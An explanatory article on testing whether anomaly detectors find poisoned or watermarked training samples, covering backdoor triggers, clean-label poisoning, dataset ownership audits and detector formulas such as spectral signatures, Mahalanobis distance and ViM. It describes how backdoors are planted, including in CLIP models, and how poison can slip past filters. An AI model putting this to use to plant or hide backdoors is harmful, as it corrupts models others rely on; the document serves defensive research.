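# Testing whether anomaly detectors can find modified training data

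## Modified training data, input filters and dataset audits

Developers often train machine-learning models on examples scraped from the web or downloaded as a published dataset, which gives whoever supplied the data some influence over the model. By changing or adding a small share of the examples, a supplier can make the finished model misbehave (*poisoning*) or leave a trace in it that later shows whose data was used (*watermarking*). A developer worried about either can run an anomaly detector over the data before training and remove whatever looks odd. Researchers have often tested whether such detectors find the changed examples, but they have used the same names for rather different measurements, so it is easy to mistake a figure for one for a figure for another.

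A *modified sample* is a training example that someone deliberately changed or added, for any reason. A detector gives every sample an anomaly score. A *filter* is a detector that also removes samples before training if their scores are beyond a threshold.

### A published collection and a suspect model

Suppose an owner has 2,000 short video clips, each labelled with the action it shows. Before publishing them, the owner adds faint noise to 20 clips, 1% of the collection, without changing any labels. A developer downloads the collection, filters it, trains an action-recognition model on the rest and sells access to the model, although the licence forbids commercial use. The owner suspects this but can only send clips to the model and read its answers. Deciding from those answers whether the developer used the collection is called a *dataset audit*, and the model being examined is called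 the *suspect model*.

The case follows an experiment in *VICTOR* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used public collections of action clips and by default added noise to 1% of the clips, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The owner of a collection publishes the noisy versions of these clips and keeps the originals private. For a comparison group of clips, the owner publishes the originals and keeps noisy versions private. The owner then runs the suspect model on both versions of every clip in the two groups and records how far its confidence in the correct label drops from the original to the noisy version. If the model was not trained on the collection, the drop should be about the same in both groups. If it was, it has already learned from the noisy versions of the 20 modified clips, so the drop for those clips should be smaller. The audit uses the average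 drop in the comparison group, capped at 0.05, as a threshold, and the model is judged to have been trained on the collection if a rank test finds the drops for the modified clips significantly below it.

*DATABench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that covers all dataset audits. An audit is a function A(D, M, I) of a dataset D, a suspect model M and auxiliary information I, such as a secret pattern that only the dataset's owner knows. It outputs 1 if the model is at least partly trained on D, and 0 otherwise. In the paper's account, the owner controls what happens before publication and can query the model afterwards, but doesn't know what the developer did in between, including any filtering.

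### Same technique, opposite purposes

A data owner may also modify training data maliciously. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines poisoning as an attack on a learning system during its training stage, and classifies these attacks by their goal. Some degrade the model's overall performance, which ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal. Others change its answers only on a few chosen inputs or on inputs that contain a particular pattern. The model then looks normal on a standard test, so a developer has more reason to look for these attacks in the data.

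A watermark can use exactly the same procedure as a poisoning attack. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) applies existing poisoning attacks to protect datasets. Its three requirements for a watermark are ones a poisoner would share: it should barely affect the model's accuracy, cause some distinctive behaviour, and not attract the attention of whoever uses the data.

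Work on poisoning treats the developer who runs the filter as the defender. Yuan and colleagues treat that developer as the attacker, because the filter might destroy an owner's evidence. So if a filter catches only 3% of the modified samples, a poisoning paper would report this as a security weakness, while a watermarking paper would report it as an advantage of the method.

The parallel between poisoning and watermarking has limits. Yuan and colleagues deliberately avoid planting misbehaviour, since a third party who discovered it could exploit it. Removing every poisoned sample solves the developer's problem, but removing every watermarked sample may not solve the owner's. Shao and colleagues suggest that it arguably does, because the model then has not learned from the protected data. That seems right when the owner has marked everything worth protecting. It is much less convincing for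 the video collection, where a developer who discards the 20 noisy clips still trains on the other 1,980, and the owner can no longer show it.

### Labels and triggers

How easily anyone can find a modified sample depends heavily on whether its label is still correct. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a *dirty-label* example in which the attacker stamps a white square of 3 × 3 pixels into the corner of randomly chosen images and relabels them all as one fixed class. A person who looks at such an image next to its label can see that the label is wrong.

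The square is also a *backdoor trigger*, a pattern that a poisoned model has learned to associate with an answer the attacker chose. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the idea. Its best-known example is a street-sign classifier that classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, so a developer checking the model on ordinary photographs would notice nothing.

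In a *clean-label* modification, the sample keeps its correct label. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) added slightly altered, correctly labelled pictures of frogs to a training set so that the model would mistake one particular picture of an aeroplane for a frog. The aeroplane picture itself was unaltered and contained no trigger. When they retrained the whole network, the attack worked up to 60% of the time with about 50 altered pictures. When they retrained only the last layer of a network that told dogs from fish, a single altered picture was enough in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average.

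An attack can combine a trigger with correct labels. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) introduced attacks of this kind because standard dirty-label poisons were easy to find by inspection. Checking about 300 images was enough to turn up about 20 with visibly wrong labels, a clue that correct labels remove. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an inspection in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that left labels intact, which is close to guessing. However, according to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples to work.

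The owner's noisy clips are clean-label, so a filter that looks for wrong labels won't find any. The clips also have no trigger in this sense, because the noise isn't meant to cause a wrong answer.

### Two things called "input-level"

The phrase "input-level detection" is ambiguous, because an input can be a training sample or a query to a finished model. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use it for queries in *TED++*, where a detector in front of a deployed model decides whether each incoming image carries a trigger. They call the removal of poisoned training samples "data purification". *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by sorting defences according to whether they act before, during or after training, or when the model is used. Other methods test the finished model as a whole rather than individual samples, as the survey *Backdoor Attacks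 and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes. Below, "input-level detector" means one that scores training samples, unless queries are explicitly mentioned.

Filtering "before training" means before training the model that the developer will actually use, but it may come after training a throwaway model. The detector in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, first trains a classifier on the suspicious data, including the poison. It then uses that classifier's internal features to compare each sample with a few clean samples of the same class (30 per class by default). The developer deletes the flagged samples and trains again.

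Good results with queries do not carry over to training data, or vice versa. A training filter can use the labels and look for groups of samples that are odd in the same way, whereas a query screen has to classify each input as it arrives, without a label. In the frog attack, a query screen has nothing to find because only training pictures are modified.

Query screening can also defeat an audit without changing the training data. Shao and colleagues tested this against Li and colleagues' trigger-based watermark by placing an outlier detector in front of the model to intercept suspicious queries. One detector cut the share of the owner's trigger queries that got the expected answer from 100% to 1.79%, while another left it at 99.63%. These figures don't measure whether a filter would have found the watermarked images in the training set.

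### Two tables with the same headings

Back to the 2,000 clips. Say the developer's filter discards 100 of them, and that 1 of the 100 happens to be a noisy clip. Counting clips gives this table (the numbers are invented):

| | Filter flags the clip | Filter keeps the clip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified clips | 1 (true positive) | 19 | 20 |
| Clean clips | 99 (false positives) | 1,881 | 1,980 |

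The *sample-level* true-positive rate is 1/20, or 5%, and the false-positive rate is 99/1,980, also 5%. Discarding 100 clips at random would also have removed 5% of the modified ones on average (the *chance rate*), so the filter did no better than chance.

Next, suppose that five developers each train a model on the filtered collection and five others train on unrelated clips. The owner audits all ten models:

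| | Audit accuses the model | Audit clears the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the collection | 5 (true positives) | 0 | 5 |
| Models trained on other data | 0 (false positives) | 5 | 5 |

The *audit-level* true-positive rate is 1.000 and the false-positive rate is 0.000. Both tables describe the same experiment, and they are consistent because the anomaly detector left 19 of the 20 noisy clips in the training set, so the trace stayed in the models. A reader who sees "true-positive rate 1.000 after anomaly detection" without the tables could easily and wrongly conclude that the detector was perfect.

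Published detection rates are easy to confuse because some are measured per sample and others per audit. Yang and colleagues report sample-level true-positive rates above 99.5% and false-positive rates below 2%, averaged over the attacks they tried on each of three image datasets. These results are good for a developer who wants to remove poisoned data. Yuan and colleagues report an audit-level true-positive rate of 1.000 and false-positive rate of 0.000 after applying five standard outlier detectors, which is good for a dataset owner who wants the watermark to survive filtering. In their standard set-up, these rates come from 10 audits of models trained on the protected clips and 100 audits of models trained on other clips, so the perfect true-positive rate is based on only ten decisions and could partly reflect luck.

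An audit that still works after filtering doesn't prove that the filter missed the modified samples. Yuan and colleagues infer from their audit results that the detectors "cannot effectively remove modified samples", but they don't report how many modified clips each detector removed. Their filtering test used I3D, a standard video-recognition network, and UCF-101, a collection of more than 13,000 clips. In a separate experiment with the same network and collection, they modified only 0.5% of the clips instead of 1%, and the audit was still right every time. So a filter that caught half of the modified clips might well have produced the same perfect rates. The comparison is not exact, because an owner who doesn't know which clips the filter removed would still query the model about all of them, and the missing ones would dilute the signal. The rates do more or less rule out a filter that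 removed nearly all of the modified clips.

### What a test can ask

The easiest thing to test is whether the filter flags the modified samples. This requires a list of the modified samples and a list of the samples the filter flagged. It doesn't require training the final model. The result is two sample-level rates to compare with the chance rate.

Checking whether poisons still have an effect after filtering requires retraining the model on the remaining data. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the model shows the planted behaviour. After Yang and colleagues removed the flagged samples and retrained, this rate averaged below 1% on each dataset, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of what a perfect filter would have given. Accuracy matters here because a filter can defeat any attack by discarding most of the data. Han and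 colleagues therefore require a filter to stop the attack, preserve accuracy and discard few samples. Against backdoor attacks, only one of the rival methods they tested achieved a significantly lower attack success rate than their own, and it discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50%. A high sample-level detection rate also doesn't guarantee a harmless model. Where a single altered picture is enough, as in the dog-and-fish experiment, a filter that removes 49 poisons out of 50 may still fail to stop the attack.

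The question of whether the audit still decides correctly arises only for watermarks. Answering it takes the most work, because it requires a whole set of models, some trained on the collection and some not. The audit can also fail for reasons unrelated to filtering. When Yuan and colleagues stopped training after 10 passes through the data, without filtering out any clips, their audit recognised only 30% to 50% of the models trained on the smaller of their two main collections. The models had learned too little from any of the clips, and their accuracy on ordinary test clips was also 16 to 36 percentage points lower.

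## How input-level detectors score a training sample

Whether a filter removes the modified samples depends first of all on how its detector computes the anomaly score. Most detectors work on what a neural network computes from the pixels rather than on the pixels themselves. A classifier processes an image or clip layer by layer into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, the *feature vector* h. Its last layer computes the *logits*, one number per class, from h, and the *softmax* function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) sorts detectors by which of these they use and points out that each step loses information.

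Most of the well-known detectors come from *out-of-distribution detection*, the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. They usually score queries, but the same formulas can also score training samples, given a trained network and usually a reference set, a small collection of samples known to be clean. Text filters often use quite different scores, such as perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. Below, a higher score always means a more suspicious sample, although some of the papers use the opposite sign.

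### Scores from the class probabilities

The simplest detector uses only the largest class probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, introduced it under the name *maximum softmax probability* (MSP):

score(x) = −max_k p_k(x)

p_k(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k for sample x. A clip with a top probability of 0.40 scores −0.40, which is higher and therefore more suspicious than the −0.98 scored by a clip with a top probability of 0.98. MSP needs a trained classifier and some clean samples to set a threshold.

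Hendrycks and Gimpel measured detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal sample. Guessing gives 50%. With a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, MSP reached 95% when the anomalies were pictures of scenes from another collection. But the probabilities themselves are not trustworthy. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%.

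MSP has two further weaknesses for finding modified training samples. It doesn't use the label in the dataset, so a stop sign mislabelled as a speed-limit sign gets a low anomaly score if the classifier predicts "stop sign" with high confidence. And if the developer trained the classifier on the poisoned data, the classifier may have learned the trigger and give its prediction high confidence. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector that uses this effect, Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags the samples with the *lowest* training loss. MSP would rank the same samples among the most normal.

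A different problem arises when many classes are similar. A classifier may split its probability between two classes because a clip could show either action, even though nothing about the clip is unusual. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed *KL matching* as a remedy. The method runs the classifier on clean samples, groups them by predicted class and averages the probabilities within each group. The average for class k is a template d_k, the typical prediction for that class. The score is the difference between a sample's probabilities and the closest template:

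score(x) = min_k KL(p(x) ‖ d_k), where KL(p ‖ d) = Σ_j p_j log(p_j / d_j)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 for two identical lists of probabilities and grows as the lists become more different. The clean samples don't need labels because the classifier's predictions determine which template each one goes into.

Suppose there are three actions, and the first two look so alike that the template for the first is (0.55, 0.43, 0.02). A clip with these probabilities scores 0 under KL matching, whereas MSP would treat it as suspicious. A clip with (0.55, 0.02, 0.43) has the same top probability and therefore the same MSP score, but its divergence from the template is 1.26. Unless another template is closer, KL matching flags it as an unusual kind of confusion.

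KL matching still computes its score from the probabilities, so a modification that leaves them unchanged doesn't affect the score. If the classifier confidently assigns a poisoned sample to the attacker's class, the sample's probabilities will closely resemble that class's template. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that the method's computational requirements grow with the square of the number of classes, which is fine for 1,000 classes but prohibitive for tens of thousands.

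### Distances between feature vectors

Other detectors skip the probabilities and measure how far a sample's feature vector is from those of clean samples. The most direct version is the *k-nearest-neighbour* (k-NN) detector of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They rescale every feature vector to length 1, giving z = h/‖h‖, and compute the ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the sample to every reference sample. The score is the distance to the k-th nearest one:

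score(x) = ‖z − z(k)‖

The method assumes only that anomalies lie far from normal samples, not that the features follow a particular distribution. The CIFAR-10 experiments used k = 50.

A developer without a clean reference set can compare the training samples with each other, but then a group of more than k nearly identical poisoned samples can go undetected, because their nearest neighbours are other poisoned samples. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing samples within random batches of 1,024. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned sample will usually be the only one in its batch, so its neighbours are clean and far away. The poisoned samples' distances to their nearest neighbours fell sharply as the share of poison in a batch rose, but the neighbour-based detectors still found poison when it made up 10% of the data.

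Distance alone also misses the altered frog pictures of Shafahi and colleagues. The attack gives a frog picture nearly the same features as the targeted aeroplane, so the picture may have many close neighbours. It is odd because its neighbours are aeroplanes but it is labelled "frog". *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence against this kind of attack, deep k-NN, which removes a sample if its label disagrees with the most common label among its neighbours in feature space.

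Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, although some features vary far more than others among clean samples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures a deviation relative to the normal variation in its direction. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, that records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

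score(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

For a class with two uncorrelated features, mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) from the mean is a²/4 + b²/0.25. This is 2.25 for the point (3, 0) and 9 for (0, 1.5). In Euclidean distance, however, (3, 0) is twice as far from the mean as (0, 1.5). Two detectors that differ only in which of these distances they use therefore rank the two samples in opposite order.

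The Mahalanobis order makes more sense here because, if the features follow a normal distribution, about 32% of clean samples score above 2.25 and only about 1% score above 9. Leaving aside the rescaling to length 1, a k-NN detector with enough reference samples would probably give the same order, even though it uses ordinary distance. Clean samples are about 29 times as dense around (3, 0) as around (0, 1.5), so (3, 0) has much closer neighbours.

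Real features may not follow a normal distribution. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on their networks' features and rejected normality for each class. The formula also requires inverting S, which is impossible with fewer reference samples than features unless the developer adjusts S first. The calculation can fail numerically even with plenty of data, as it consistently did when Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tried it with 1,000 classes.

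An advantage of the Mahalanobis distance over MSP is that it can be large for a sample the classifier is confident about. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version that ignores the classes detected anomalies about as well as the original, and concluded that the score does not depend on the classifier's confidence.

*ViM* (virtual-logit matching) uses both features and logits. The last layer usually turns a long feature vector into a shorter list of logits, so some changes to the features don't affect the logits. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers changed images drastically in this way while the classifier remained confident. To detect such changes, ViM first shifts the origin of the feature space so that the last layer has no constant terms. It then finds the *main subspace*, which is spanned by the D directions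 that account for most of the training features (the top eigenvectors of XᵀX, where the rows of X are the shifted feature vectors). The part of a new feature vector outside this subspace is the *residual* r. For example, if there are three features and the clean samples all lie close to a horizontal plane through the origin, the residual of (3, 4, 1) is about (0, 0, 1), and its length is the point's height above the plane.

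*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists the length of the residual as a detector in its own right, but it is only half of ViM. ViM multiplies the length by a constant α, which makes the product as large, on average over training samples, as the largest logit. It then uses the product as the logit of an extra class, meaning roughly "none of the above", and takes that class's softmax probability as the score:

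score(x) = exp(α‖r‖) / (exp(α‖r‖) + Σ_j exp(l_j))

where l_j is the logit of class j. A sample scores high if its residual is large and its logits are small. The size of the main subspace is a matter of convention. *In or Out?* (2023) follows the original advice and uses 1,000 directions for networks with at least 2,048 features, 512 for those with at least 768, and half the number of features for smaller ones.

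ViM should catch modifications that add a component to the features that clean samples lack. It will miss a modification that moves the features only within the main subspace and leaves the classifier confident. A learned trigger might well meet both conditions if the developer fits ViM to the poisoned data. The trigger keeps the classifier confident by raising one logit, and its direction could become part of the main subspace if there are enough poisoned samples.

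### Density and clusters

Suppose a collection contains 30 clips of an unusual sport that differ a lot from one another. All of them have distant neighbours, so a k-NN detector may flag all 30. The *local outlier factor* (LOF), a method from 2000, avoids this by comparing the density around a sample with the density around its neighbours. Huang and colleagues use a simplified version:

score(x) = (1/k) Σ_o D(x) / D(o)

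where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of x, and D is the distance from a sample to its own k-th nearest neighbour. If D is 2 for a sample and 0.5 for each of its neighbours, it scores 4. A clip of the unusual sport whose D is 2, with neighbours whose D is also about 2, scores about 1. The original LOF follows the same idea with a more elaborate measure of distance. Neither version helps with a modified sample in the middle of a clean crowd, and a large enough group of similar poisoned samples can again hide itself.

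An *isolation forest*, a method from 2008, doesn't measure distances. It splits the data at random, for example at a random value of a random feature, and splits each part again until every sample is alone. An outlier tends to be alone after few splits. The method repeats this with many random trees, and the usual score is

score(x) = 2^(−m(x)/c)

where m(x) is the average number of splits needed to isolate x and c is the average to be expected for a dataset of that size. A typical sample scores 0.5, and one that needs half the usual number of splits scores about 0.71. The method requires neither labels nor a reference set. Because it compares each sample with the data as a whole, it can miss one that is odd only by the standards of its immediate surroundings.

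The same detector can perform very differently depending on the data and the network. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues used an isolation forest to detect photographs of unfamiliar objects, with a network trained to recognise several objects per picture, and got an AUROC of 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues got 99.7% with the same method on images containing a small patch as a trigger. They took the features from CLIP, a type of network trained on images and their captions, after training it on the poisoned data.

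*DBSCAN* sorts samples into clusters. The user chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A sample with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another belong to the same cluster, along with any other samples within the radius of a core point. DBSCAN labels the remaining samples as noise, which a filter can remove, but doesn't give each sample a graded score.

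Telltale, the detector Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) present in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, records each sample's loss throughout training, discards the part before the model has converged, and converts the rest into frequencies. It then clusters these frequencies instead of the samples' features. Since any trained model has a loss, this also works for tasks other than classification. Telltale uses DBSCAN because it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. A clean dataset should form one cluster and a poisoned one might form two, but a developer doesn't know which they have. DBSCAN puts a dense group of poisoned samples in its own cluster instead of marking them as noise, so the developer still needs a rule for deciding which clusters to distrust.

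### Detectors designed for poisoned data

Poisoned samples often come in groups that share a trigger and a label. Several detectors use this by training a network on the suspicious data and then examining the samples of each label together.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) is based on the observation that a poisoned network can give two samples the same label for different reasons. It labels an ordinary speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of the sign's own features, but gives a stop sign with a trigger the same label because of the trigger and the stop-sign features together. The method takes the feature vectors of all samples with a given label, reduces them to a few dimensions and divides them into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm repeatedly assigns each sample to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the mean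 of its samples, until the assignments stop changing. In the paper's experiments, k-means was faster and more accurate than DBSCAN, another clustering algorithm.

K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so developers often use the silhouette score to check whether the split is meaningful. For each sample, the score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the sample's own cluster and b is the average distance to the other. Values near 1 mean the clusters are well separated, which would suggest poison. However, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that scores for image sets with and without backdoor samples overlapped heavily, and many clean sets had some of the highest scores. The study used backdoors that models had picked up in ordinary training, which may be harder to separate than planted ones. Still, clean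 classes can contain natural subgroups, and the silhouette score can't be used to distinguish these from poison.

*Spectral signatures* replaces clustering with a projection. In Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, the procedure is to train a network on the data, collect the feature vectors of all samples with one label, subtract their mean m and find the direction v in which they vary most. This direction is the top singular vector of the matrix of centred features. Each sample's score is its squared projection on v:

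score(x) = ((h − m) · v)²

The developer removes the highest-scoring samples from each class and trains a new network.

The method works because poisoned samples stretch the class in one direction. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the clean and poisoned means are a distance Δ apart, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two means. When this added variance is much larger than the natural variance, v points roughly along that line, and the poisoned samples have the largest projections. Tran and colleagues prove that the groups are separable if Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. This guarantee requires Δ to be at least 11σ with 5% poison and 24.5σ with 1%, but smaller gaps may be enough in practice. In one experiment with marked cars labelled as cats, the poison raised the largest singular value of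 the class from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second largest only from 892 to 1,031.

A few scattered modifications don't produce this effect. Say the 2,000 clips from the earlier example cover 20 actions with 100 clips each, and the owner has added noise to one clip of each action, so no class contains a group of noisy clips. A single noisy clip would have to lie about 10σ from the others in its class to add as much variance in its direction as the clean clips already have.

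Squaring the projection makes the score independent of the sign of v, which is arbitrary because v and −v describe the same line. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) doesn't square the projection and flags samples whose projection is far above the mean. With the wrong sign, the poisoned samples end up far below the mean instead, so anyone using the unsquared version has to determine the correct sign first.

Spectral signatures give higher scores to samples that lie further along the main direction of the data, while the residual used in ViM gives higher scores to samples that lie further from that direction. The two points from the Mahalanobis example show this difference. The first feature is the main direction there because it has the larger variance.

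| Score | Point (3, 0) | Point (0, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance from the mean | 3 | 1.5 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2.25 | 9 |
| Length of the residual outside the main direction | 0 | 1.5 |
| Squared projection on the main direction | 9 | 0 |

Spectral signatures fails if the natural variation of a class is larger than the variation caused by the poison. *SPECTRE* tries to remove the natural variation first. It estimates the mean μ and covariance S of the clean samples with robust statistics, which limit the influence of a poisoned minority. It then *whitens* the features h by computing w = S^(−1/2)(h − μ). After whitening, clean samples have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so any direction with clearly more variance is suspicious.

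Suppose 5% of the samples in the example class are poisoned and all sit at (0, 1.5). The total variance is then 3.8 along the first feature and 0.34 along the second. Spectral signatures projects onto the first feature, which has the larger variance, and gives every poisoned sample a score of 0, the lowest possible. Whitening divides these variances by the clean values of 4 and 0.25, which gives 0.95 and 1.38. The second feature now has the larger variance, so the poisoned samples score 9, while clean samples average 1.

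SPECTRE can also take several directions into account. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) writes its score in terms of the covariance matrix C of all the whitened samples, including the poisoned ones. In slightly simplified notation:

score(x) = wᵀQw / tr(Q), with Q = exp(β(C − I)/(‖C‖ − 1))

where I is the identity matrix, tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries, and ‖C‖ is the largest variance in any direction. The parameter β sets how strongly the score favours directions with excess variance. At β = 0, Q is the identity, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of features. As β grows without limit, the score becomes the squared projection of w on the single top direction, which is spectral signatures on whitened features.

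Gao and colleagues classify SPECTRE as needing clean samples, but Yang and colleagues ran it without any, which its robust estimates make possible. Both spectral signatures and SPECTRE need an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, because it determines how many samples to remove. In their comparison, Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the number of poisoned samples and the class they were in, which a real developer would not know.

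Yang and colleagues' own detector, SCR, corrects for natural variation one sample at a time. For each sample, it finds the weighted average of clean feature vectors from the same class that comes closest to h, and subtracts it from h. It then estimates a shift that many of the remainders in a class share, and scores each sample by its projection onto that shift. The length of the remainder would be a worse score, because a few references can also approximate an unusual but clean sample poorly. Like spectral signatures, SCR depends on the modifications having something in common, because otherwise they produce no shared shift.

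*SCALE-UP* needs only a model's predictions. It multiplies all pixel values of an image by several factors, such as 3, 5 and 7, caps them at the maximum brightness and runs the model on the results. The score is the share of factors for which the predicted class stays the same. An ordinary picture soon becomes too washed out to recognise, but a strong trigger often still works, so a poisoned image tends to score close to 1. SCALE-UP was designed for queries to a deployed model, but a developer can also apply it to training images, using a throwaway model that has learned the trigger. It is not designed to detect modified samples without a trigger, such as the altered frogs or the owner's noisy clips. It may also falsely flag a clean picture that is mostly pure black and white, because multiplication barely changes it.

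### Which network supplies the features

The same formula can give very different results when the feature vectors come from different networks. One option is an outside encoder, a network that someone else has trained on other data. It is convenient, and the suspicious data cannot corrupt it. But good encoders are insensitive to changes that don't matter for their task. If an encoder gives a noisy clip almost the same features as the original, no formula applied to those features can find the noise.

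Yuan and colleagues took this option in their filtering test. They ran MSP, k-NN, KL matching, Mahalanobis distance and ViM on features from R3D-18, a pre-trained video network, and fitted the detectors to a small set of unmodified clips. A different network might have responded more strongly to the noise. Before publication, the owner trains a model on the original clips and picks the clips to modify from among those whose noisy version changes that model's predictions most. The owner's model therefore responds to the noise, but R3D-18 may not respond in the same way. A developer can't simply copy the owner's model, because the originals of the modified clips are private.

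The other option is to train a network on the suspicious data, as detectors designed for poison do. Tran and colleagues tried applying spectral signatures directly to pixels, but this failed because a trigger of a few pixels is tiny compared with the differences between photographs. A network trained on the poisoned images learns that the trigger predicts the label, which is how the poison works, and its later layers amplify the trigger enough to make it detectable.

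This suggests that a trigger the network has barely learned should be harder to find, and Huang and colleagues' results partly support this. They trained CLIP with two different image networks on data containing correctly captioned poison. With ResNet-50, the attack succeeded 95% of the time and a k-NN detector reached an AUROC of 96.8%. With a vision transformer, the attack succeeded only 19% of the time and the AUROC fell to 69.2%. But another attack, which subtly warps the image and changes the caption, succeeded only 12% of the time on the transformer, and the detector still reached an AUROC of 98.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 for filtering even when the developer plans to train a different network afterwards.

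Training a model on modified data can also make that data harder to detect. Yuan and colleagues' audit relies on the model becoming more confident about the noisy clips as it trains on them. If the developer used that model to compute MSP, the noisy clips would look more normal than they did before training.

Even within one network, a detector's performance depends on which layer it uses. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often detected anomalies better than the final features. Tran and colleagues reported results for the second-to-last block of their network because using it removed the most poisoned images on average. Choosing the block this way required knowing which images were poisoned. A developer without that knowledge may do worse, although Tran and colleagues say that many of the later layers worked.

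How the network was trained also has a large effect. Sun and colleagues tested k-NN with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and photographs of house numbers as anomalies, and set the threshold to keep 95% of the normal images. The detector missed 28% of the house numbers when the network was trained in the standard way, but only 2.4% when it was trained to place images of the same class close together.

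### Foreign images and small changes to ordinary ones

Out-of-distribution detectors get worse as the anomalies become more similar to the normal data, and a clip with faint noise is more similar to an ordinary clip than a house number is to a photograph of an animal or vehicle. When Sun and colleagues tested the better of their two networks on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs are much like CIFAR-10's but show different classes, the share of anomalies it missed rose from 2.4% to 38.8%. Hendrycks and Gimpel found the same pattern in text. Using a network trained on newspaper articles, MSP recognised words from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but words from blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, with only 61%. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), KL matching reached 71% and 82% on the two image collections most similar to the normal data,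 and 85% to 91% on three less similar ones.

A lightly modified sample is usually closer to the normal data than any of these, because it is a normal sample apart from the modification. For k-NN with a fixed reference set, a modification that moves the rescaled feature vector by a distance δ changes the score by at most δ. If clean samples' scores vary by much more than δ, the modified sample doesn't stand out. The Mahalanobis distance is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. In the two-feature example, moving a sample from the mean by 0.5 along the first feature gives it a Mahalanobis distance of 0.25, while the same move along the second gives it a distance of 1.

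Small changes to pixels can still cause large changes in features. Lee and colleagues tested their detector on adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. For one strong attack on CIFAR-10, it flagged 95.8% of the altered images while passing 95% of the normal ones. This is good evidence that such detectors can find more than foreign images. It is weaker evidence about watermarks and poison, because adversarial changes are designed to move that particular network's output, and the detector combined several layers using weights learned from examples.

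Detectors may also give their highest scores to samples that nobody modified. Huang and colleagues ranked the images in CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and found placeholders reading "this image is no longer available" near the top, along with a birthday-cake picture that occurred 798 times with the same caption. Nobody seems to have planted the cake pictures as poison, but they had a similar effect on a model trained on CC3M. Huang and colleagues recovered a pattern from the model that, when pasted onto other images, produced the cake-related answer 92% of the time.

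## Measuring how many modified samples a detector catches

An anomaly score only ranks the samples, so a developer also needs a threshold to filter them. To judge the filter, the developer can compare the share of modified samples it catches with the share of all data it discards. A filter that catches 13% of the modified samples is useful if it discards only 0.1% of the data. If it discards 11%, it is nearly useless, because removing 11% of the data at random would catch about 11% of the modified samples.

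### From a score to a decision

The simplest rule is to discard a fixed share of the data, such as the 5% of samples with the highest scores. The developer doesn't need clean samples to apply this rule and knows in advance how much data they will lose. But they lose the same amount whether or not anyone has modified the data. If 20 of the 2,000 video clips are modified, a 5% filter removes 100 clips, and 80 of those are clean even if the detector ranks the modified clips highest.

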